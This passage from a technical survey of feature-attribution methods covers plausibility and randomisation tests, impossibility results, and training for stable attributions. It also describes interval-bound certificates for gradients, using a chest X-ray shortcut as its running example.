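A developer who wants to know whether a model uses the hospital tag mostly cares about the effect of large changes, such as adding or removing the tag, but the gradient measures the effect of small ones.

### Tests of plausibility

Plausibility tests compare the attribution with a person's annotation. Let $R$ be the set of relevant features, those with a 0 in the mask. *Intersection over union* is

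$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap R|}{|T_k(x) \cup R|}$$

If an annotator marks 100 pixels as relevant and 60 of them are among the 100 highest-scoring pixels, the value is 60/140, or 0.43. A cruder test, the *pointing game*, only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated region. Another measure is the share of the total attribution that falls on masked features, which is 5/7 in the toy model.

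None of these tests involves changing an input and checking the model's response. A program that outlined the lungs and never used the classifier would pass them all. Low overlap is just as ambiguous. DeYoung and colleagues collected words that people had marked as justifying a label in several text tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that attribution methods that did well on model-based tests often missed those words. This could mean that the methods were wrong or that the models used other words.

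Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a known shortcut in the training text, verifying that the trained model uses it, and then checking whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut near the top. This tests fidelity against a known answer and doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the model should use. A later section covers a 2026 experiment on guided models in which plausibility and behaviour also diverged.

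### Four hard cases

Suppose a method returns the same lung-shaped map for every X-ray and every model. The map is perfectly robust and, if the lungs are always in about the same place, highly plausible, but it is useless because it doesn't depend on the model. It would fail a deletion test on a model that uses the hospital tag, but could well pass on a model that happens to use the lungs. A constant map isn't always wrong, though, since the gradient of a linear model is correct and is the same for every input.

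A saturated function is harder to judge. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the first section equals $\min(x, 1)$, so at $x = 2$ its gradient is zero although the feature decides the output. Its fragility is also zero for every $\epsilon$ below 1. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth version, $1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 0.034, while setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by 0.993. Moving $x$ by up to 0.1 changes the gradient by only about 0.02. If $x$ is the hospital tag, the low score is fairly robust, and an annotator would find it plausible. It is faithful to small changes in the tag's brightness but greatly understates the effect of removing the tag.

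Duplicate features cause a different problem. Say $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the data, like two copies of a hospital stamp. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ then make identical predictions on every real input, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(½, ½)$. Each gradient is faithful to its own model, because the models would behave differently if someone erased one stamp.

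With $\max(x_1, x_2)$, erasing one stamp doesn't change the output, because the other can stand in for it, but erasing both takes the output to zero. A test that removes features one at a time would therefore give each stamp a score of zero. The gradient doesn't exist where $x_1 = x_2$, and where they differ even slightly, it puts all the weight on the larger one.

The Shapley value also depends on how one fills in absent features. For the model $f = x_1$, replacing absent features with independent samples gives $x_2$ no credit. Inferring them from the features that are present gives $x_2$ half the credit, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Only the independent replacement matches what the model would do if someone changed $x_2$. Duplicates are a realistic worry for chest X-rays, because Zech and colleagues found that many separate image regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

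Near a decision boundary, the attribution sometimes should change. For example, a network might label a photograph of a cat and a dog "cat" with a probability of 0.501. A tiny change to the photograph flips the label to "dog", and the heatmap for the predicted class moves from the cat to the dog. Most robustness measures don't penalize this shift, because they only compare inputs with the same predicted class.

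Suppose the function $f(x) = |x|$ is a score that an applicant wants to raise. At $x = 0.01$ the applicant should increase $x$, and at $x = -0.01$ the applicant should decrease it. The gradient gives the right direction at both points, since it is $1$ at the first and $-1$ at the second. But the inputs are close together and the outputs are identical, so even the output-aware measure of Kiourti and colleagues counts the change in gradient as fragility. A continuous attribution that was right at both points would have to pass through zero between them, and there it would give the applicant no direction. Fokkema and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of conflict. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes it as showing that continuous methods can fail to give the right direction at inputs where that direction should switch.

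### What a complete attribution leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more sweeping result of their own. They consider someone who knows only the attribution at $x$ and wants to know how the model behaves when feature $j$ moves within a distance $r$ of its current value. For example, does the output rise or fall, or does it stay the same? The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is *complete*: the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output on some baseline distribution. The baseline can also be a single input, such as a black image.
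2. The method is *linear*: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature gets the score that it would get from its own function alone.
3. The baseline isn't confined to the neighbourhood of $x$. One training example a bit further away is enough.
4. The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour near $x$ that the user wants to test for, it contains the models that behave that way near $x$ and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere.

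Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the completeness and linearity premises. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the richness premise, at least when the behaviour in question is piecewise linear.

The theorem applies to any two behaviours near $x$, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. If the rule's worst-case success rate is $a$ on rising models and $b$ on falling models, then $a + b \le 1$. A coin flip reaches this bound, with a success rate of ½ on each.

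The proof works by bending the model where the user isn't looking. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x)$ minus the average output on the baseline. Someone can therefore leave the model alone near $x$, change it further out, and obtain any score at all. Three functions are enough to see this, using integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 at the input $x = 2$:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 2 |
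|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(x, 3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Between 1.5 and 2.5, one function rises, one is flat and one falls, but all three have the same attribution. Integrated gradients was supposed to handle saturated functions like the flat one better than the gradient, and it does if we want to know what happens when the feature goes to zero.

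This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients fails on typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce models with helpful structure. But they also prove that, for models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ between a quarter and half of the time.

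They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. The tasks were to tell from the attribution which way to move a feature, and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods performed close to chance on the three image datasets.

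The image result is probably less of a problem for guiding a model than it sounds. Each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel has a tiny effect on an image classifier. A mask over a hospital tag covers many pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment didn't test any.

The theorem shows how little a user can infer from any one method of this kind. It doesn't show that attribution methods are bound to disagree, as Sarpong and Commey take it to. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are much less so. Their wording fixes the size of the change before the model is chosen, which is too strong for a rich class of models, since a function can be flat at $x$ and turn steep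 within any distance chosen in advance. The result holds if the distance may depend on the model, but the gradient at $x$ gives no information about that distance.

The other option is to skip the attribution and query the model. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, then $n$ random queries detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within distance $r$ with probability at least

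$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{Lr}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $r = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries find a single sensitive feature 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 queries for 90%, and it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An exhaustive search of a whole hospital tag is therefore hopeless. But a developer who has a specific change in mind, like the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues, only needs to make that change and compare the outputs.

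### Logits that hide a feature

The attributions so far have been attributions of "the output", but a classifier has several. A network with $C$ classes computes logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged on every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything.

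Suppose the toy detector has a pneumonia logit of $2x_1 + 5x_2$ and a healthy logit of 0. Subtracting $5x_2$ from both makes the pneumonia logit $2x_1$, with gradient $(2, 0)$, and the healthy logit $-5x_2$. The hospital tag disappears from the pneumonia heatmap, but the detector relies on it exactly as much as before. An attribution penalty on the pneumonia logit alone would be zero for this model.

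We can avoid this problem by differentiating something that the shift can't affect, such as the difference between the two logits, a probability or the loss. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise compares saliency maps computed before and after the softmax. Two models that behave identically near an input have the same map after the softmax but can have very different maps before it. A drawback of using probabilities is saturation, where the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. At $(1, 1)$ the detector's probability of pneumonia is 0.9991, and its gradient is about $(0.0018, 0.0046)$. The tag still ranks first, but both scores are small because the probability is so close to 1, even though the model uses both features.

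The same point applies to fidelity tests. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. Kiourti and colleagues use logits both to decide which inputs are similar and to measure fidelity, so adding the same function to every logit could change their results without changing any prediction.

Logit gradients usually look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brings this implicit model closer to the real images. The gradients became more structured and did better on explanation tests, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the match made the gradients less structured and worse on the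 tests. If they are right, a clear outline of a cat in a heatmap partly reflects that the network has learned what cats look like, and doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses the outline to tell cats from dogs.

### Randomising the model

At a minimum, an attribution should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of this in 2018, which Sarpong and Commey summarise. One is to replace the network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer, and recompute the heatmap. The other is to train a network on data with shuffled labels and compare its heatmaps with those of the properly trained network. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

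According to Sarpong and Commey, the plain gradient passed the test with random weights. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which change how gradients are passed backwards through a network, failed it. Gan and colleagues compare the heatmaps that persist after randomisation to the output of an edge detector. Such a map traces the outlines of objects in the image whatever the network does, and those outlines are probably why it looks so convincing.

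The constant lung-shaped map fails both tests, although it is perfectly robust. Passing the tests proves much less than failing them, because a heatmap of random noise seeded with the network's weights would also pass, since it would change whenever the weights did. In later work, Sarpong and Commey argue that a pass or a failure applies to a particular implementation, architecture and dataset, not to a method's formula. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular measures of fidelity agree only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranked lowest by another.

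These tests also don't rule out deception, because a developer can train a model whose attributions look harmless even though it relies on a forbidden feature.

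## Training networks whose attributions are stable

Developers can train a network so that its attributions change little when the input changes slightly. One way is to adapt adversarial training, which searches a ball around each training example for the input with the highest loss. The developer instead searches for the input whose attribution differs most from the example's, and trains the network to reduce that difference.

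### Penalising the worst attribution change

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, minimise the following quantity, averaged over the training examples:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\big)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss with the correct label held fixed, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $s$ measures the size of a list of scores. The attribution $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ is integrated gradients applied to the loss instead of a class score, with the training image $x$ as the baseline instead of a black image. Each score is therefore one feature's contribution to the change in loss from $x$ to $x'$.

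Integrated gradients always sum to the change in the function they explain, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x,x') = \ell(x') - \ell(x)$$

Suppose $s$ is this plain sum and $\lambda = 1$. The objective becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big(\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big) = \max_{x'} \ell(x')$$

because $\ell(x)$ doesn't depend on $x'$ and cancels. The right-hand side is adversarial training, which is thus a weak form of attribution training.

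The sum of the scores is a weak penalty because scores of opposite sign cancel. If moving from $x$ to $x'$ lowers the loss by 3 through the lungs and raises it by 3 through the hospital tag, the scores are $(-3, 3)$ and their sum is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the sum of absolute values, $\|\cdot\|_1$, which is 6 here. One version of their method adds this term to the ordinary loss, and another adds it to the adversarial loss.

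To first order, the method penalises the size of the gradient rather than gradient fragility, which is the largest change in the gradient within the ball. For $x'$ close to $x$, each score is approximately $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}(x'_i - x_i)$, so the largest possible total is about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this first-order result by showing that their objective becomes an older penalty on the input gradient, by Drucker and LeCun, when the integral is approximated by its first term.

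The toy model $2x_1 + 5x_2$, for example, has zero gradient fragility, but the penalty still pushes its weights down. For one-layer classifiers like this one, Chen and colleagues prove that the absolute-value version with $\lambda = 1$ is identical to adversarial training. The worst $x'$ moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the scores are positive and none cancel.

In Chen and colleagues' example of a windflower photograph, 0.1% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attributions stayed in the top 1,000 after an attack on an ordinary network, compared with 58.8% and 60.1% on networks trained with the two versions. The attribution term was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, and they suspect that current optimisers don't minimise the attribution term effectively.

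A network can also lower the penalty by flattening its output. Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, argue that training of this kind can end in a degenerate state where the first and second derivatives are both close to zero. Their evidence is visual. The heatmaps were sparse and nearly black, and all ten people they asked found that the maps didn't line up with the object. They add a term that pulls the heatmap towards that of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. They evaluate the result by multiplying stability by similarity to an adversarially trained network's map. The adversarially trained network gets the maximum similarity score by construction, so the combined score is a poor way to compare methods.

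### Comparing whole attributions

Ivankay and colleagues generalised the objective in *FAR*:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} d\big(S(x'),\, S^{T}(x)\big)$$

$S$ can be any attribution with usable derivatives, and $d$ can be any smooth measure of difference. The target $S^{T}(x)$ is normally the attribution at the original input, but a developer with annotated maps could use those instead.

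In their own method, AAT, $S$ is integrated gradients with a black baseline and $d$ is $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. Doubling every score leaves $r$ unchanged, so the network can't satisfy this penalty just by shrinking its gradients. A second method, AdvAAT, moves the ordinary loss inside the maximum, so that the search looks for inputs that both raise the loss and disturb the attribution. Their results on CIFAR-10 were:

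| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-100 intersection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.0% | 17% |
| Adversarial | 80.3% | 43.9% | 66% |
| AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 86% |
| AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 90% |

AAT produced robust attributions in a network that misclassifies almost every adversarial example. The size of the gradient probably explains much of this. An attacker can change the output more when the gradient is larger, as in the toy model's $7\epsilon$, and AAT does nothing to reduce the gradient's size.

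Ivankay and colleagues also found a conflict between the two kinds of robustness in AdvAAT. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, raising $\lambda$ made the attributions more robust but lowered accuracy under attack. AAT lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on a reduced version of ImageNet, where it raised the top-300 intersection from 8% to 91%.

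These scores depend on details that have little to do with the method. Ivankay and colleagues trained ordinary networks on handwritten digits from seven weight initialisations. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the top-k intersection for the gradient ranged from 9% to 27%. The result also changed with $\beta$, the smoothness parameter the attack used to work around the ReLU's missing second derivative. At extreme values of $\beta$ the attack fails, so the network looks robust when it may not be, and only a proven bound would rule this out.

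Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, object that Chen and colleagues' penalty treats a given change the same on an important pixel as on an unimportant one. Let $A_i$ be the original score of pixel $i$ and $\Delta_i$ its change. Their first regularizer is

$$\sum_{i:\,A_i\Delta_i<0} |\Delta_i| \;+ \sum_{i:\,A_i\Delta_i>0} |A_i\Delta_i|$$

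If a pixel scores 0.5, a drop of 0.1 costs 0.1 and a rise of 0.1 costs 0.05. The same rise on a pixel that scores 0.1 costs only 0.01. (They compute $\Delta$ as integrated gradients from $x$ to $x'$. This has the same total as the difference between the two ordinary attributions, but individual scores can differ, because the straight line from the black image to $x'$ doesn't pass through $x$.)

The second regularizer converts attributions into probability distributions over pixels and compares them with the uniform distribution $U$:

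$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{runner-up}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}})$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Minimising this expression concentrates the attribution for the true class on a few pixels and spreads out the attribution for the class the network ranks second. This assumes that objects occupy a small part of the image, which is reasonable for flowers but less so for diffuse lung disease.

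On Fashion-MNIST, the median top-k intersection under attack was 39.0% after ordinary training, 46.1% after adversarial training, 72.1% with Chen and colleagues' method and 81.5% with both new regularizers. Either regularizer alone gave about 79%. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 90.9%, and the others had between 85.4% and 85.7%. On a dataset of flower photographs, the new method raised the intersection only from Chen and colleagues' 66.3% to 69.5%, while adversarial training alone raised it from 8.1% to 55.9%.

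These experiments also suggest that the conflict between robust predictions and robust attributions depends on the training objective. On the flower dataset, Sarkar and colleagues' method reached 51.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.9% for adversarial training, and also increased the top-k intersection. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy under attack was slightly lower than that of adversarial training, at 71.6% compared with 73.0%.

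All these methods make training slow. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so updating the weights requires a second derivative. With 50 points on the path, as in Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, a single attribution requires 50 gradients, and the inner search differentiates through them again at every step. The new regularizers increased the training time of Chen and colleagues' method by up to 20–25%.

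### Lowering the curvature

A second approach skips the search for a worst input and makes the network less curved everywhere. For a single unit $g(w^\top x)$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the bound

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |g''(z)|\; \|w\|^2\, \|x'-x\|$$

If $g$ is softplus, its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. A developer can therefore halve the bound by halving $\beta$, or quarter it by halving the weights.

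Dombrowski and colleagues, whose 2019 theorem has the same two ingredients, tested both remedies in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They replaced ReLU with softplus at a small $\beta$ and used *weight decay*, a standard loss term that keeps weights small. They also penalized the norm of the Hessian directly. Each change made explanations more robust, and the combination worked best. The Hessian penalty reduced the Hessian norm a lot but the weights only a little, so it does more than shrink the weights. Weight decay also helped accuracy, and no network trained without it reached 86.5%.

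The Hessian of a network that takes 224-by-224 images has about 2.5 billion entries for a single colour channel. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes the exact penalty as usually infeasible and applies it only to three tabular datasets. For images one has to estimate it. If $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|Hv\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2$$

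where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Computing $Hv$ takes roughly one extra backward pass and never requires writing down $H$.

Smoothing the activation functions takes little compute, but doing it after training can destroy the network's accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function, and its accuracy on ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. Its attributions hardly changed under attack, but the classifier was useless. Training with the smoother function from the start gave 75% accuracy.

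### Stability from a large learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This requires no added penalty and no change to the architecture.

For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}c\,\theta^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ with $(1 - \eta c)\theta$. Repeated steps approach the minimum only if $c < 2/\eta$. At higher curvature, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle where the curvature is below 200, but with 0.1, only where it is below 20. Networks trained close to this limit, the *edge of stability*, end up in flatter regions of weight space.

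Attributions depend on curvature in the input, and the first layer shows how the two are linked. Let $W$ be its weights. Changing the input by $\delta$ has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by $\Delta = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$, because

$$(W + \Delta)\,x = Wx + W\delta = W(x+\delta)$$

The size of $\Delta$ is $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$. If the loss curves gently in every direction in weight space, it must therefore curve gently in every direction in input space too:

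$$\text{input curvature} \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2} \times \text{weight curvature}$$

This holds for the loss on one example, but the learning rate limits the curvature of the average loss, so the loss on individual examples can still be sharply curved. Large weights can also cancel the gain. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a larger learning rate gives lower expected input curvature, but only if a ratio like $\|x\|^2/\|W\|^2$, summed over the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They also assume that training has nearly converged and that the loss is twice differentiable, but a ReLU network's loss isn't.

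The experiments trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. To measure sensitivity, they scaled each attribution to length 1 and searched for the nearby input whose attribution differed most from the original's, subtracting a penalty for any change in the network's output. Sensitivity is at most about 2, and lower is better.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
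|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

Training with a large learning rate matched the gradient penalty almost exactly, in about a quarter of the training time. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the learning rate had to differ between parts of the network, and the gain was small because the baseline was already stable.

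Accuracy also rose, which suggests that the baseline's learning rate was too low. A developer who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore have most of this benefit. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method that explicitly trains for flat regions of weight space, reduced the ResNet's sensitivity only to 0.30. It should have done better if flat weights were the whole explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full-size ImageNet and pre-trained transformers to future work.

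### Attention scores

Many people explain transformers with attention weights instead of gradients. For each position in the input, an attention layer computes a score for every other position, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights serve as the attribution.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a large learning rate can make this kind of attribution less robust. Their argument depends on the *entropy* of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal and zero when one position has all the weight. An attack can't change the weights much if the layer can only produce nearly equal ones, but if it can produce sharply peaked ones, an attack might move the peak to another position, for example from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. They prove that the largest possible change grows as the lowest attainable entropy falls. In an earlier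 bound by Zhai and colleagues, this minimum falls exponentially as the layer's weight matrices grow, and in the experiments those matrices grew with the learning rate.

The proof covers any weights that the layer's entropy allows, even those that no small input change can produce. It therefore shows that the upper bound on the damage rises, but not that the damage itself does. Measurements on ViT-B/16 give some evidence that the damage rises too, since the attention layers whose entropy was furthest from uniform were also the most sensitive to attack.

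Replacing the softmax with attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1 restored the benefit of a large learning rate when the layer used a suitable activation function. This result supports the explanation, but a developer would have to retrain an existing transformer to make this change, and Mehrpanah and colleagues don't present it as a finished remedy.

### Sparse heatmaps from adversarial training

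Adversarially trained networks have gradient maps with high scores on a few pixels and almost nothing elsewhere. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the limit placed on the attacker. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, so adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours gradients with many zeros. For example, the gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have Euclidean length 5, but their absolute values sum to 7 and 5, so the second is penalised less. If the limit were instead on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, the penalty would be on the gradient's Euclidean length, and both gradients would be penalised equally.

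Lunk and colleagues make this rigorous for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]$ measures how large the network's weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The theorem concerns a close variant of adversarial training that coincides with the usual form only for particular losses.

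The experiments suggest that the mechanism also operates in deeper networks. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, larger budgets gave gradients with smaller absolute sums and more entries near zero. Counting entries below a fixed threshold is a flawed test because shrinking the whole gradient also increases the count. However, a measure that doesn't depend on scale showed the same trend. As the explanation predicts, that measure didn't rise with weight decay or when the attacker's budget limited the length of $\delta$.

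The sparse map correctly describes a network that responds to fewer pixels, but those pixels may be the wrong ones. The network could be relying on a hospital tag, for example, which also takes up few pixels.

### Stability relative to the output

Adversarial training makes heatmaps more similar under random noise, but Bhusal and colleagues found that it did worse on *relative output stability*, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the logits (lower is better). For the plain gradient, adversarial training raised the score from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. They conclude that explanations from adversarially trained networks can fluctuate even when the prediction stays the same and the logits barely change.

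Part of the increase in the ratio may come from its denominator, the change in the logits, because adversarial training makes the logits less responsive to small input changes. If the heatmap changes by 0.2 in both networks, but the logits change by 0.1 in one and 0.05 in the other, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4 even though the heatmaps are equally stable. The result still shows that adversarial training stabilizes predictions more than explanations.

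The proposed remedy is a smoothing block near the start of the network. If $M$ is the layer's output, arranged as a stack of two-dimensional feature maps, the block computes

$$M + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(M)\big)$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each map with a fixed Gaussian filter, and the convolution learns how to mix the blurred maps. Adding $M$ back preserves detail. The block lowered relative output stability to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.77 on Imagenette, both still above the ordinary network's values. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (2.54). Heatmaps became more similar under noise and stayed about as sparse.

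Bhusal and colleagues also showed heatmaps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. When asked to pick the most comprehensible of three, 58% chose the map from the network with the smoothing block, 27% chose the map from plain adversarial training, and 15% chose the map from ordinary training. This study tested plausibility, and a separate deletion-style test of fidelity gave mixed results. On Imagenette, the block improved the score for the plain gradient from 0.13 to 0.19 but slightly lowered it for integrated gradients, from 0.40 to 0.38.

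The networks that produced these maps were less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training and was 80.8% with the block. On Imagenette, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with the block, while accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 13.5%.

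## Proven bounds on attributions

An attack may fail to change an attribution because the attribution is stable or because the attack is too weak. For example, it can stall on the flat pieces of a ReLU network. The largest change an attack finds is only a lower bound on gradient fragility. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* that defences against ordinary adversarial examples often failed once attackers adapted.

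A *certificate* gives an upper bound instead. It is a mathematical proof that a quantity stays within stated limits for every allowed change of the input. If the best attack found changes the gradient by 0.2 and a certificate rules out any change above 0.3, the developer knows that the largest possible change is between 0.2 and 0.3. A certificate that only rules out changes above 50 would give the developer almost no information.

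### Intervals forward, then backward

Wicker and colleagues use *interval bound propagation*. They give the network a range for each feature instead of a single value, and work out a range for everything the network computes. Take the function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

and suppose $x$ can be anywhere in $[0.5, 0.9]$. In the forward pass, the input to the first ReLU lies in $[0.5, 0.9]$. It is always positive, so the derivative of that ReLU is 1. The input to the second lies in $[-0.5, -0.1]$, so its derivative is 0. The backward pass multiplies each derivative by the unit's weight and adds the results, which gives $1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 = 1$. This proves that the gradient is exactly 1 at every input in the range.

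On $[0.8, 1.2]$, the input to the second ReLU lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Its derivative is 0 at some of these inputs and 1 at others, so the backward pass has to use the whole interval $[0, 1]$:

$$1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot [0, 1] = [1, 4]$$

Here the bounds are tight, because the gradient is 1 just below $x = 1$ and 4 just above it.

The same procedure works for networks with many layers. Describe the ranges entering a layer by their centres $c$ and half-widths $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ then turns them into

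$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The backward pass starts with the range of the derivative at the output and multiplies ranges together, layer by layer. The product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The result is a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the input gradient, and the whole calculation costs about as much as four forward passes.

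A developer can turn these limits into a certificate. If the score for cloudy lungs must lie in $[1, 4]$ and the score for the hospital tag in $[0, 0.5]$, no nearby input can make the tag rank first. To rule out a particular target heatmap, Wicker and colleagues move each of its scores to the nearest value within the limits. This gives the closest heatmap to the target that the limits allow. If it is still too far from the target, the attack is impossible.

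These bounds do not measure how well an attribution reflects the effect of large input changes. For example, the gradient of $\min(x, 1)$ is zero throughout $[1.5, 2.5]$, so it gets a perfect certificate there, even though removing the feature by setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Why the bounds get looser

Suppose a network contains two identical units with weights $+1$ and $-1$:

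$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The output is always 0, and so is the gradient. But on $[-0.1, 0.1]$ each unit's derivative lies in $[0, 1]$, and the backward pass returns $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1, 1]$. The two derivatives are always equal, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it allows for the impossible case where one is 1 and the other is 0. The true gradient always lies within the limits, but they can be far too wide.

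The problem grows with depth because every layer loses information in this way. Consider a linear layer that replaces the pair $(a, b)$ with

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

Applying it twice gives back the original pair, so 20 such layers leave the input unchanged. But the half-widths grow by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ at each layer, and after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too large. In a ReLU network, wider ranges also mean that more units have input ranges that span zero. The derivatives of these units are bounded only by $[0, 1]$, so the backward pass multiplies more uncertain numbers.

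Mixed-integer programming can in principle make the bounds exact, but the computation it requires grows exponentially, and Wicker and colleagues consider it infeasible even for their small convolutional networks.

### Certificates for small networks

Ordinary training usually produces networks whose bounds are too wide to be useful. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the bounds to the training loss:

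$$\ell(x) + \alpha \sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

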